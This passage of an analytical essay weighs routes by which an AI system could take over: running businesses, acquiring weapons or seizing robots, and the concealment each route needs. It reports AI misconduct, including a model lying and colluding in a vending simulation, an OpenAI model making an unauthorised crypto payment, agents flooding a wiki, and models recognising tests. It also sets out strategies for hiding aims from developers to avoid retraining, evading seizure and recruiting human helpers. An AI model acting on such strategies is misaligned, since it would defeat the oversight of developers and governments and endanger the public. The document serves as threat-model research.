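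By November, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82%, while GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models in that round met the employee standard on any task. In research tasks, they reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better human work. This would be a serious fault in a business with no human staff, because nobody would notice that the product was bad.

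Still, a business can make money with work that Epoch would send back. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, which is work people pay for. Epoch also dropped a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If the two rounds of the test are comparable, Fable gained 17 points from one version to the next, so the remaining gap may close soon.

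### Vending machines, cafés and start-ups

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, tests AI by giving it businesses to run. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model manages a simulated vending machine business for a year, and its score is the money in its account at the end. GPT-6 Astra led the September 2026 rankings with an average of $15,515 over five runs, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182.

*AI Got Downright Ruthless When Told to Run a Vending Machine* (LampLighter, 2026) shares a TechCrunch report that Opus 5 lied and colluded its way to the top of the rankings in July. Real suppliers and competitors can sue or warn each other, so tactics that make money in a simulation might ruin a real firm.

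Andon Labs then had models run real start-ups, as Faisal (2026) describes in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business and no human help. Every business had a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting and email. The models could create other agents to do some of the work. The businesses had to offer easy refunds, deliver within 24 hours and sell something that a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

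All 15 businesses lost money. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists some of them:

| Business | Sales | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same Day Funeral Programs | 2 | −$503 |
| Santa Picked Up | 4 | −$177 |
| Rescheck Desk | 4 | −$134 |
| Translated by Tomorrow | 1 | −$104 |
| Exhibit Volume | 0 | −$18 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89. It sold nothing and spent only $65 per business on advertising. A model that did nothing would have beaten it, so the ranking is weak evidence of which model is best at business.

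The losses aren't very strong evidence of incompetence either. Few human founders could make a new company profitable in 77 hours, and the rules banned cold outreach, which is how many companies find their first customers. Astra also refused to accept websites' terms of service, which a system determined to get rich might accept.

Longer experiments show more of the typical failures. In April 2026, Andon Labs put an agent called Mona, based on Google's Gemini, in charge of a café in Stockholm with a budget of $21,000. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, got permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. Human staff made the coffee and received Mona's instructions through a messaging service.

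Mona was much worse at running the café from day to day. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered so late that the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and canned tomatoes that no dish used. Andon Labs blamed the model's limited context window, since old orders dropped out of it. After about a month the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000, some of it on setup.

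A shop that Andon Labs opened in San Francisco the same month has also struggled. Its AI manager fired an employee in August (Barmann, 2026, *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*). A month later, *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (Slashdot, 2026) relayed an SFGate account of a shop with no customers that was losing money fast. Barmann thinks the shop has little purpose beyond marketing Andon Labs. If he is right, even good sales would be weak evidence of business skill, because customers might come just to see the AI.

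Hostile customers are another problem. In an earlier experiment, Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated an AI-run vending machine into giving away its entire stock, and the business went bankrupt. The reporters had only a story to gain, but an AI-run company with millions in its account would attract professional fraudsters. Once they found a trick that worked on one copy of a model, they could try it on thousands of others.

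### From a good week to a good year

A firm can survive many small mistakes but not a single ruinous one, such as emptying its account or signing a terrible contract. Suppose one AI avoids ruin on 99% of days and another on 99.9%. Their chances of surviving a week are 93% and 99.3%, so a short test would hardly distinguish them. Their chances of surviving a year are about 3% and 69%, so the second AI could run a company that the first would almost certainly ruin.

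An AI could reduce this problem by running many companies at once and keeping the ones that survived. But copies of one model probably share its weaknesses, so a single fraud or market change might bring down most of the companies together. People also often fail at business, and an AI that could start companies cheaply enough could afford a failure rate that would bankrupt a human investor.

Running a company also involves much that time horizons don't measure. A manager has to decide what is worth doing and may wait months to find out whether it worked. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considers Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but his standard explicitly excludes dealing with other people and the physical world, which take up much of the day in most firms.

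Nobody has published anything close to a convincing test of whether an AI can run a firm. In such a test, the AI would run several businesses in different industries for at least a year, and human founders would be given the same money for comparison. The AI would pay for its own computing, deal with people trying to cheat it and get no help when things went wrong. It would also have to trade without customers knowing that an AI was in charge, or at least without publicity about that fact. If most of its businesses made a profit and it reinvested the money well, it would be hard to deny that the AI could run a firm.

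### Paying for its own computers

An independent AI has to earn its running costs before it can accumulate anything. At the Zero Energy rate, those costs are about $96,000 a year per copy. GPT-6 Astra's final balance in the vending simulation would cover roughly two months. A system that had stolen its own weights might pay less, since it would owe its developer nothing, but it would still need chips and electricity.

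An AI system that earns more than it costs to run can spend the surplus on more copies of itself. If each copy costs $96,000 a year and earns $120,000, the surplus pays for a quarter of another copy, so the number of copies grows by about 25% a year and doubles in roughly three years. If each earns $192,000, the number doubles every year. If each earns $90,000, the system gradually runs out of money. A small improvement in skill that takes the system past the break-even point could therefore matter far more than a large one that leaves it below that point.

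Competition makes it hard to get past that point through honest work. A rogue copy of a public model would be selling something customers could already get from the developer at close to cost, and it would also have to pay to stay hidden. To make a large profit, it would need to be better than the public models, have information that others lacked, or break the law. An unreleased model might well be better, and hacking would give almost any system a way to steal money or trade on secrets.

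The system would also need somewhere to keep the money. Banks check identities, as cloud companies do, and models from early 2025 could not reliably pass such checks. The 2026 start-ups avoided this problem because Andon Labs supplied the bank accounts. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports that the company also signed the café's lease before handing the café to Mona. These experiments tested how well AI spends money that people have already let it use.

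An AI can hold cryptocurrency by itself, since anyone who knows the secret key can spend it. To own land or a data centre, it needs a person or company to hold the title. The holder could keep the property, and the AI could not sue. It might pay holders so well that stealing made no sense, or split the property among several people, but each additional person could report it.

### How large a share of the world?

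Some people think an AI could take over by economic means only if it controlled a substantial fraction of the world's resources. The largest companies are worth trillions of dollars and still obey courts. An AI with 1% of the world's output would face opponents with the other 99%, as well as the police and the armies.

Others point out that small groups have seized power from very weak positions. In 1532, Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with 168 men, and within a few years the Spanish controlled most of an empire of millions. An AI that was much cleverer than its opponents might need even fewer resources to start with.

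Which intuition is right depends heavily on how much of their resources the AI's opponents use. Suppose an AI controls 2% of the world's output. If everyone else devotes 1% of their output to stopping it, the AI has about twice as much to spend on the contest as they do. If they devote half, as some countries did in the Second World War, they have almost 25 times as much as the AI. A small share might therefore be enough only if the AI's opponents were divided or did not see the danger.

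Pizarro had this kind of luck. The Inca empire had just fought a civil war, disease had weakened it, and many of its subjects were willing to join the Spanish. Most small groups that try to conquer empires fail, and few people remember them. His success is also poor evidence for an economic takeover, because he got the gold by taking power.

The East India Company is a better precedent. It began in 1600 as a group of London merchants. By 1765 it had the right to collect taxes in Bengal, and in the early nineteenth century it had an army of around 200,000. So a trading company can come to rule territory, but this one took more than a century and a half and needed soldiers as well as money. Even after conquering much of India, it remained vulnerable to the state that had granted its charter, and the British government took over its territories in 1858.

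### Keeping wealth from a state

Most wealth consists of claims that other people agree to honour. A bank balance is an entry in the bank's records, and a share has value because courts will enforce it. In 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves, and Russia could not get them back even though it had nuclear weapons. An AI with the same sum in the bank would be in a weaker position than Russia was.

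Factories and data centres are harder to freeze than money, but they are easy to find and police can enter them. An AI could spread its property across many countries so that no single government could seize it all. That would help against one hostile government, but much less if the governments of the main economies agreed that the AI threatened them all.

The law can also protect an AI's wealth. Many countries do not let the government take a company merely because it has grown powerful. If the AI's companies paid their taxes and had human shareholders, including pension funds, officials would need a new law or evidence of a crime to seize them, and the shareholders might fight the seizure for years. Lobbying could also delay a new law. But a government can suspend these protections in an emergency, and an obvious attempt at takeover would probably count as one.

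People's dependence on an AI might protect it for longer. Suppose its companies run a country's payments and food deliveries, and shutting them down would cost $50 billion a week. A government that could replace them in four weeks would lose $200 billion, but one that needed 40 weeks would lose $2 trillion, and people might run out of food first. The AI's bargaining power here depends on how long people would have to manage without its companies, and little on how much money it has. A fairly small company that ran something essential could be harder to confiscate than a giant one that made luxury goods.

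People can depend on a business without depending on its owner. In 2008, the British government nationalised the failing bank Northern Rock. The staff went on serving customers, and the shareholders got nothing. If an AI merely owned a payments company, the state could take the company from it in the same way.

If the AI also did the staff's work, a government that seized the company would become its legal owner, but the AI would still run it. The AI could refuse to work for the government, or keep working and quietly serve its own ends. Replacing human workers helps the economic route most by making seizure less effective. On the gradual disempowerment account, a government might also come to rely on such companies for most of its revenue, and then have much less reason to confront them.

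Even then, the government might have another AI that could do the job. If several developers sell systems that can run a payments network, society depends on AI in general, but any one system is fairly easy to replace. Dependence would protect an AI only if it were much better than the alternatives, controlled them or reached an agreement with them. Governments could weaken this protection by keeping a second supplier ready and practising the switch.

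An AI would probably be able to earn wealth before it could stop a state from taking it. If it made a billion dollars, a government could still seize all of it in an afternoon. To be safe, the AI would need to become almost impossible to replace while people still tolerated it, which could take years even if its business skill improved very quickly. Even then, if a government decided that stopping the AI was worth any amount of disruption, the AI would need some way to resist by force.

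## Developing or seizing weapons

An AI that had to resist a government by force could develop new weapons or take control of weapons that people have already built. The bundle for a new weapon probably includes:

- the knowledge to design it
- physical production, including materials, equipment and testing
- a way to deliver it
- hands to do the work, whether human or robotic
- the AI's own survival afterwards

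An AI that seized existing weapons would not need to design or produce them, but it would need access to them and a way to stop their owners from disabling them. Seizing weapons may therefore become possible at a very different time from developing them.

The date also depends on the weapon. Samuel Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* sorts eight weapons technologies by how soon advanced AI might make them more dangerous. It puts cyberattacks and biological weapons first, partly because they depend heavily on software. Autonomous drones, automated military command and faster weapons research come next, followed by nanoweapons, orbital weapons and advanced nuclear arms. It covers misuse by people, but an AI acting for itself would face many of the same practical obstacles.

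### Could AI kill everyone?

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2025 report by the research organisation RAND, studied the most extreme use of weapons. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could cause human extinction, not whether it would try.

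The collapse of civilisation would not count as extinction, because Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. *Extinction of the human species*, an academic review, uses a similar standard, under which a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone, in all the environments where people live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce.

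The team found no plausible way for AI to meet this standard with nuclear weapons. Nine countries hold a little over 12,000 warheads. Even if an AI launched them all, people are too numerous and too spread out for the explosions to reach everyone. The resulting fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's usable farmland. Vermeer expects that such a war would be cataclysmic but some people would survive.

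Pathogens worried the RAND team more. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, but Vermeer thinks a combination of engineered pathogens could probably kill close to 100%. The main obstacle to killing everyone is that some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them after the disease had killed many of the people who kept its computers running. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team could not determine whether pathogens were a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out.

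The third case was deliberate heating of the planet. Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, since people could move, even to the poles. But industry can make greenhouse gases that are far more powerful than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred megatons of these gases, less than the world's annual plastic production, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. RAND considered this an extinction threat and a possible disproof of its hypothesis. However, the team was unsure how AI would help, since someone would have to run an enormous industrial programme without international monitors noticing.

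Considering each method separately may understate the danger. The RAND report acknowledges that an attacker could combine them, so a disease would not have to be as deadly if another weapon killed many of the survivors.

### RAND's four requirements

Vermeer's team identified four things that an AI would need in order to wipe out humanity:

- an objective of causing extinction
- control of the key physical systems, such as the means to launch missiles or the plants that make chemicals
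- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to carry on without people to maintain it

They concluded that an AI would need all four of these to succeed, but did not show that all four would be enough.

The fourth requirement, survival without human maintainers, fits some cases better than others. An AI that used a pathogen would have to keep hunting for survivors after society collapsed. But powerful greenhouse gases would keep heating the planet even if the AI that released them had stopped working, and The Sociable does not include this requirement among the three minimum capabilities it lists for the heating case. So even for extinction, the necessary abilities may depend on the weapon more than a single list suggests.

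### Control takes far fewer deaths

By RAND's standard, an attack that left a million people alive would have failed. The Existential Risk Observatory replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that people who seize power seldom kill everyone they want to rule. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people. The Netherlands, with 9 million inhabitants, then surrendered because further resistance seemed pointless. At that rate of roughly one death for every 8,000 people, taking control of a world of eight billion would kill about a million.

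One reader objected that the Observatory had unfairly changed the question, since RAND had deliberately limited its study to extinction. The Observatory answered that losing control makes extinction much easier. An AI that already ruled could order some people to kill others, or have a few people build a weapon under a false pretext, and it could take as long as it liked. This is a good reply because an AI that couldn't kill everyone from its starting position might still be able to after taking over, a possibility RAND's three cases largely leave out.

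The Dutch example makes taking control look too easy, though. German troops had invaded four days before the bombing and were already fighting in Rotterdam, so Germany had an army ready to occupy the country. It also threatened to bomb other cities. In Britain, where no German army had landed, bombing killed more than 40,000 people in 1940 and 1941. Britain lost several times the share of its population that the Netherlands lost in Rotterdam, but it did not surrender. An AI with a terrible weapon but nobody to occupy territory might also fail to force a surrender.

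Humanity has no single government that could surrender for everyone. On the other hand, if an AI defeated every major power, no foreign armies would be left to help. In the Second World War, the Dutch government fled to London, and foreign armies eventually freed the Netherlands.

The Observatory also criticised RAND for considering only three methods, since a superintelligence might think of others. That is true, but another reader pointed out that the Observatory had not offered a concrete alternative. Without one, it is hard to work out what another weapon would require.

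### Which requirements remain?

An AI that wants control does not also need to want human extinction. It may have good reasons to keep people alive, since they can work for it.

To take over by threat, an AI would still need to control physical systems, but it would only have to make resistance look hopeless, which could take far less force than reaching every isolated village. However, hacked missiles, like a hacked power grid, would make a poor threat because crews would start disconnecting them as soon as the AI revealed that it controlled them. An AI might therefore be better off with weapons that people had willingly put under its command.

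The ability to persuade people also matters less, because an AI could pay them. The Observatory suggests that it could rob banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and hire people to do what it could not. It criticizes RAND for thinking that a pathogen attack would require capable robots and overlooking hired workers, though The Sociable's summary of the study lists human help as an alternative to robots. Hiring should be easier when the goal is control rather than extinction, because workers who discovered the plan might hope for a reward from the future ruler instead of expecting to die with everyone else.

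To threaten people with a weapon, an AI would have to reveal it at some point, even if it had hidden its preparations, because people can't be frightened by a weapon they don't know about.

An AI that used weapons to threaten people, rather than kill them all, would mostly not need the ability to survive without human maintenance, because the people who run power stations would still be alive. But depending on them would weaken its threats. If it threatened an attack that would also cut off its own electricity, people might reasonably think it was bluffing. A smaller threat, such as destroying one city far from its data centres, would be more believable. An AI that could run its own power stations could credibly make much larger threats, so independence from people would still be a great advantage even if it wasn't strictly necessary.

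RAND's conclusion is therefore a poor guide to when a takeover by force would become possible, as its evidence on nuclear weapons shows most clearly. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* notes that the full report treats two ways AI could cause nuclear war as serious risks: deceiving the people who can order a launch, and gaining unauthorised control of the weapons. RAND does not count them as extinction risks because it thinks humanity would survive a nuclear winter. But an AI that needed only to destroy a few capitals to take over could succeed even if humanity survived.

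### In the laboratory

AI's knowledge of biology is already well ahead of what it can help an untrained person do in a laboratory. Bengio and colleagues found that AI systems match or beat experts on many tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. One model outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting laboratory procedures. AI also helps beginners with biology tasks done on a computer, raising their accuracy from about 5% to more than 17% in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026).

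The result was different for physical laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, without the models' usual safety filters, and 76 could use only the internet. Four people with AI completed the core series of tasks (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%).

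Because so few participants finished, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. When Hong and colleagues pooled results across tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and people using AI became less convinced over time that it was helping.

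The trial is decent evidence that practical skill was a bottleneck for novices in mid-2025. It is weaker evidence about a takeover in 2026 or later, because models have improved greatly since the trial and an AI with money could hire experienced scientists instead of instructing beginners. But the organisers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and nobody was trying to stop the participants, whereas someone making a weapon would have to get the equipment and materials without alerting the police.

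Slow production limits how much time an AI can save by designing weapons faster. Suppose a weapon takes 12 months to design and 12 months to produce. An AI that designs 100 times as fast cuts the total from 24 months to a little over 12. Designing 1,000 times as fast saves only about three more days. Design and production are also hard to separate. Bengio and colleagues explain that AI-generated biological designs often don't work as intended, so someone has to test them in the real world.

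This testing is getting easier to automate. AI agents can now operate some laboratory equipment and speed up protein research by running repeated rounds of design and testing. An AI that controlled such a laboratory would need less human help, though people would still have to supply and repair the lab unless robots could do those jobs.

### Robots that already exist

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) names two main barriers to robots that can work freely with their hands: teaching them to move as flexibly as people, and making them cheaply. Better AI should help with the first, and mass production with the second, since the cost of manufactured goods tends to fall by a similar proportion each time total production doubles. If a robot cost $100,000 and the price fell by 20% with every doubling, it would cost about $11,000 after ten doublings. But total production would have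 to grow roughly a thousandfold, which might take years.

An AI could also seize robots that people have already built. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a scenario in which a rogue AI hacks humanoid robots that people have bought for homes, warehouses and factories. It uses them to overcome resistance and then slowly rebuilds infrastructure under its own control. In this scenario, people do the slow industrial work of making the robots before the takeover begins. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that other plans could be faster and rely less on robots.

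Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* that millions of robots might be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. If so, a single software improvement could suddenly end the shortage of robotic hands by making the many robots already built useful.

This is a warning about the future. Vermeer and colleagues accept that many problems remain before general-purpose robots become practical. They also project that robots of all kinds will vastly outnumber the US government's civilian and military workforce this decade, but their count includes drones, driverless vehicles and household machines, most of which would make very poor soldiers. They recommend keeping robots specialised where possible. A robot that can only stack boxes is much less useful to an intruder than one that can do anything a person can.

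### Weapons under AI control

Armies are a more direct source of both robots and weapons. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that armies already use AI to identify targets and steer drones, and suggests that the pressure to let AI make decisions may be strongest in war.

An AI that gained command of an army's drones would have weapons and a way to deliver them, but it would still depend on the people who recharge, load and transport the drones. Once those people realised what was happening, they could stop work, and the drones would soon be useless. The AI's position would be much stronger if the army had also automated its supply lines and repair shops.

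People might not quickly realise who was attacking them. RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which participants played senior security advisers to the US president. They first faced a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it. The agents had spread through the world's computer systems and controlled some robots, drones, and power and water supplies.

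The participants wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, and many of these were incompatible. An AI could therefore gain time by making its attack look like another country's, and might provoke a war between its opponents. Many thought current US capabilities would be insufficient, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so widely. They wanted backup systems for essential services and a plan for finding and shutting down compromised machines, including robots.

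The exercises took only two hours each. They are useful evidence of how unprepared people felt, but they cannot show that an AI could spread and seize the machines, because the scenario assumed that it already had.

### Is production still the slowest part?

A new weapon probably still takes longer to produce than to design. AI can already do much of the intellectual work, but in the best laboratory trial it had little effect on whether beginners could finish the physical work. The gap depends heavily on the weapon. Making hundreds of megatons of gas would take a vast industry, whereas production in a small laboratory might be limited mainly by skilled staff and materials. The evidence is ageing quickly, and a similar trial with late-2026 models could have a very different result.

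A takeover might not require new weapons. If an AI seized existing ones, the slowest part would probably be keeping them working while their owners tried to disable them, which would require human crews for as long as armies need them. In September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* listed accessing real-world systems among the things AI would have to get much better at. OpenAI's models have since broken into a hardened company network, but a missile base also has guards and manual controls.

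## Whether deception is needed on every route

How early AI learns to deceive could greatly affect when a takeover becomes possible. In the earlier example with invented dates, when every route required concealment, mastering it 20 months sooner made takeover possible ten months sooner. A route that doesn't require deception could become possible before AI learns to deceive.

"Deception" covers three abilities, and an AI could be good at one and bad at another:

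- hiding its aims before it acts, so that people go on using and trusting it
- hiding its operations while it acts, such as extra copies, stolen money or a laboratory
- misleading particular people to get their help

To hide its aims, an AI mostly has to behave well. A system that meant to seize power in five years could spend that time on ordinary work such as answering email, and it wouldn't have to lie unless someone asked about its plans. Keeping this up across every copy is harder. If each conversation had a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing the aim, the chance that none had done so would be 37% after 10,000 conversations and below 1% after 50,000. A popular model probably has that many conversations in well under an hour. People would still have to notice the slip and take it seriously.

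Operations are harder to hide because they leave traces, such as electricity bills, deliveries and bank transfers. Auditors and police might spot these traces and recognize theft even if they know nothing about AI.

Misleading one person takes only a story that this person believes, often just for a while. A hired chemist, for example, has to believe in a false purpose only until the job is done. Threats, bribes and honest arguments can also get people to help without deceiving them.

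### What each route needs

On the cyber route, an AI has to hide its aims from its developer until copies of it run somewhere the developer can't reach. It then has to hide its operations very well, perhaps for months, because the computers' owners will try to remove any intruder they discover. An attack that ends before people can respond requires much less concealment. The AI has less need to mislead particular people, though it might get someone to pass an identity check for it.

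On the persuasion route, the AI would have little need to hide its activity, since talking to a minister is legal and may even be its job. But most people who would help it as an adviser would refuse if they knew it meant to rule. It would have to hide its aims from each of them for as long as it needed them, which could be years, and some of them would be experienced politicians who are used to being lied to.

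Deception on the economic route has to last the longest but is probably the least demanding. An AI can earn money lawfully and openly, and regulators inspect a company's accounts rather than its ultimate aims. But the AI must hide those aims for as long as a state could still confiscate everything it has, and becoming too useful to replace could take years.

An AI that develops a new weapon probably needs all three kinds of deception. It has to hide its aims, keep months of production secret, and mislead suppliers and staff unless they are willing accomplices. An AI that instead takes over weapons an army has put under its command has no production to hide, because the army produced them openly. It still has to hide its aims until it has command, and afterwards perhaps only for the hours or days before it makes its threat.

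| Route | Hiding aims beforehand | Hiding operations | Misleading particular people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | High, until copies run beyond the developer's reach | High, for months, unless the attack is very fast | Low and brief |
| Persuasion | High, for months or years | Low, for as long as contact lasts | High, for months or years, unless allies share its aims |
| Economic | Moderate, for years, unless people knowingly hand over control | Low, if the business is lawful | Low to moderate, while it needs people to hold its property |
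| New weapons | High, until the weapon is ready | High, for months | High, during production, unless helpers are willing |
| Existing weapons | High, until it has command | Moderate, for hours or days | Low if it already has command, otherwise high until it does |

These levels are rough judgements, and the conditions in the table matter as much as the levels. Every route normally requires an AI to hide its aims, but how much the other two abilities matter varies greatly between routes. A system that could hide its aims but couldn't run a secret operation might therefore do better in business than in hacking.

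### The case that every route needs it

Every route takes time, and people who notice an attempt while it is small can usually stop it, for example by switching off servers, freezing accounts or arresting a supplier. This is presumably why RAND's list of what an AI would need to cause extinction includes hiding its actions long enough to succeed.

Open hostility also makes the task much harder. In the earlier example of an AI with 2% of the world's output, discovery could multiply the opposition it faces by fifty. Very few improvements in its other abilities would make up for that.

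An AI also has to be released, and developers would hardly release one that announced its wish to rule. An AI that formed this wish during training would therefore have to hide it to avoid retraining or deletion. This is probably the most convincing argument that every route needs deception, because it applies before the AI has chosen a route. The argument does not cover an AI that forms such aims only after its release, when it may already be very powerful.

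The assumption that people who notice will act is weaker. They have to recognise what they see as a threat and believe that stopping it is worth what they would lose by doing so. Companies have kept developing AI after repeated incidents in which their agents broke into other organisations' systems. An AI that visibly wanted to take over the world would presumably alarm companies more than one that visibly cut corners, but an AI might never express its aims so plainly.

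### Where an AI might manage without it

The clearest exception is power that people grant openly. In one of the takeover stories that Clarke and Martin compare, people keep delegating to the system, and because nobody resists, it has no opponents to deceive. But the misleading crime figures in that story systematically produce false beliefs, so they count as deception on a broad definition, even if nobody planned it. The takeover depended on deception if people would have taken the power back had they seen accurate figures.

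An AI also wouldn't need deception if it acted faster than people could respond. How fast it would have to be depends on how quickly people respond. On 26 June 2026, an OpenAI model used a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, and made an unauthorised payment. OpenAI discovered this in September, as Forlini reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). An operation that takes a day would hardly need concealment if people took two months to respond. However, a small payment is easy to miss. People would notice a blackout within seconds, though they might take much longer to work out the cause.

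An AI may not need to deceive anyone if nobody is looking. OpenAI's agents left roughly 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. A group of outside researchers described the posts in September 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. The posts were public, but so few people were paying attention that the agents had little need to conceal them. An AI could not count on such inattention for something as large as a weapons factory, but many smaller preparations might go unnoticed.

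An AI would not need to deceive people who willingly helped it take over. Some might want AI to rule, and others might accept an honest offer of a good position afterwards. These allies would probably still have to hide the plan from everyone else, deceiving people on the AI's behalf. This can reduce the skill the AI needs, but in a conspiracy with many human members, any of them could leak the plan.

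An AI that is already strong enough can also use open coercion. It might hold weapons and territory that governments do not dare attack, as some small countries do. It does not need secrecy once it is in that position, but it has to get there first.

### Could AI win an open contest by numbers?

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems would not need superhuman abilities to defeat humanity, meaning to kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He sets aside why they would want this and assumes that they coordinate to overthrow people. They might then win because there are so many of them.

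He starts with an AI built around 2036 that can do any intellectual work a person could do remotely. Training such a system takes much more computing power than running it. Using estimates from an earlier report by Cotra, he calculates that the computers used for training could run several hundred million copies for about a year. That would be more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and roughly 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.

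The copies could then earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each machine, so their number might soon reach billions. If each earned as much as a highly paid scientist or programmer, their economy could become at least as large as the human one. Karnofsky compares this to a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

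If he is right, AIs with roughly human ability could take over without any particular superpower, provided there were enough copies of them. Deception would matter little once there were enough. The requirement would then depend partly on how much computing power is available, which doesn't fit either the view that self-improvement sets a single threshold or a simple list of dangerous skills.

Although prices will probably fall, a human-level AI might exist for some time before anyone can run hundreds of millions of copies. In the Zero Energy tests, GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $96,000 per copy per year to run. At that rate, 300 million copies would cost $29 trillion a year, or roughly a quarter of the world's output. A developer's own costs may be lower, because the $96,000 figure is close to what customers pay.

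The larger assumption is that the AI systems would coordinate. If many of them sided with people or pursued conflicting goals, adding up all the copies would greatly exaggerate the threat. Karnofsky accepts that a balance of power is a reasonable answer to many frightening stories about AI, but he thinks it fails if AI systems share aims that people don't and work together. The argument therefore depends much more on how similar the systems' goals are than on how clever each system is.

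People could also unplug the servers. Karnofsky replies that the AIs could establish "headquarters", property where they can operate safe from shutdown. Some of his examples involve deception, such as recruiting people under false pretences or making a company's servers appear to be doing useful work. He also gives examples without deception, in which the AIs could make genuine promises to their human allies, threaten people, or defend territory with military drones that people had already put under their control.

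In Karnofsky's argument, the AIs don't need deception to win the final contest, but in most versions they do need it while they prepare. He expects them to mostly behave well while they wait for an opportunity. Once a headquarters exists, people might even know that it is gathering resources and seeking independence, but be unsure how large the threat is. Hiding only the size of the threat is probably much easier than hiding the whole effort.

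### Can deception make up for weakness?

A middle position is that deception substitutes for strength, so weak systems need it most and strong ones least. A simple model makes this precise. Let *S* be the AI's strength, *R* the resistance it would face if people knew everything, and *c* the share of that resistance that concealment prevents. The AI succeeds if

*S* > *R* × (1 − *c*).

If *R* is 100, an AI with a strength of 20 has to prevent more than 80% of the resistance, and one with a strength of 60 more than 40%. An AI with a strength above 100 can act openly. This fits both the treacherous turn, in which an AI hides until it is strong enough to strike, and Karnofsky's scenario, in which the AIs need secrecy mainly while they are few.

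In the model, some weak systems can also do without deception. If people hand over power without resisting, *R* is close to zero, and even an AI with very little strength meets the condition. The claim that early attempts need deception most is therefore true only for attempts that people would oppose. How much an AI has to hide depends on its strength relative to the resistance.

However, hiding may get harder as an AI grows. One stolen copy on a rented server is easy to overlook, but a million copies need buildings full of chips. Suppose full resistance is 100, and the AI can prevent 85% of it at a strength of 20 but only 30% at a strength of 60. It would face resistance of 15 at the lower strength and succeed, but 70 at the higher strength and fail. An AI may therefore pass through a stage where it is too big to hide and too weak to win openly, so becoming stronger could even close a route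 for a while.

Deception also cannot replace strength entirely, because a takeover has to last and ruling is very hard to hide from the people being ruled. A system could govern through a human figurehead, but it would have to keep deceiving people for as long as they could remove it from power. Otherwise, a weak system that won by surprise would need to grow stronger quickly afterwards.

An AI system that could take over without deception might still use it. The strongest systems will probably be good at deception, and may hide their plans simply to avoid losses in a fight. So if a strong system behaves well, people can't conclude that it isn't hiding anything just because it wouldn't need to deceive them.

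With these changes, the middle position seems better than either extreme. It works best for hiding aims and operations, which is meant to reduce resistance, and less well for misleading particular people. A very strong AI might still need the one engineer who knows how to restart a power station, and force may not get her to do it properly, so the AI may still have to mislead her.

### How well models can deceive

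An AI's ability to deceive affects when a takeover route becomes available, but whether the AI would use that route depends partly on its tendency to deceive, which needs separate evidence. In 2025, the RAND scientist Michael Vermeer wrote in Scientific American that developers had already observed AI with the capacity for scheming and deception.

A system that can recognise a test can more easily hide its aims by behaving well during it. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that models had become more likely since the start of 2025 to distinguish tests from real use. They warned that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

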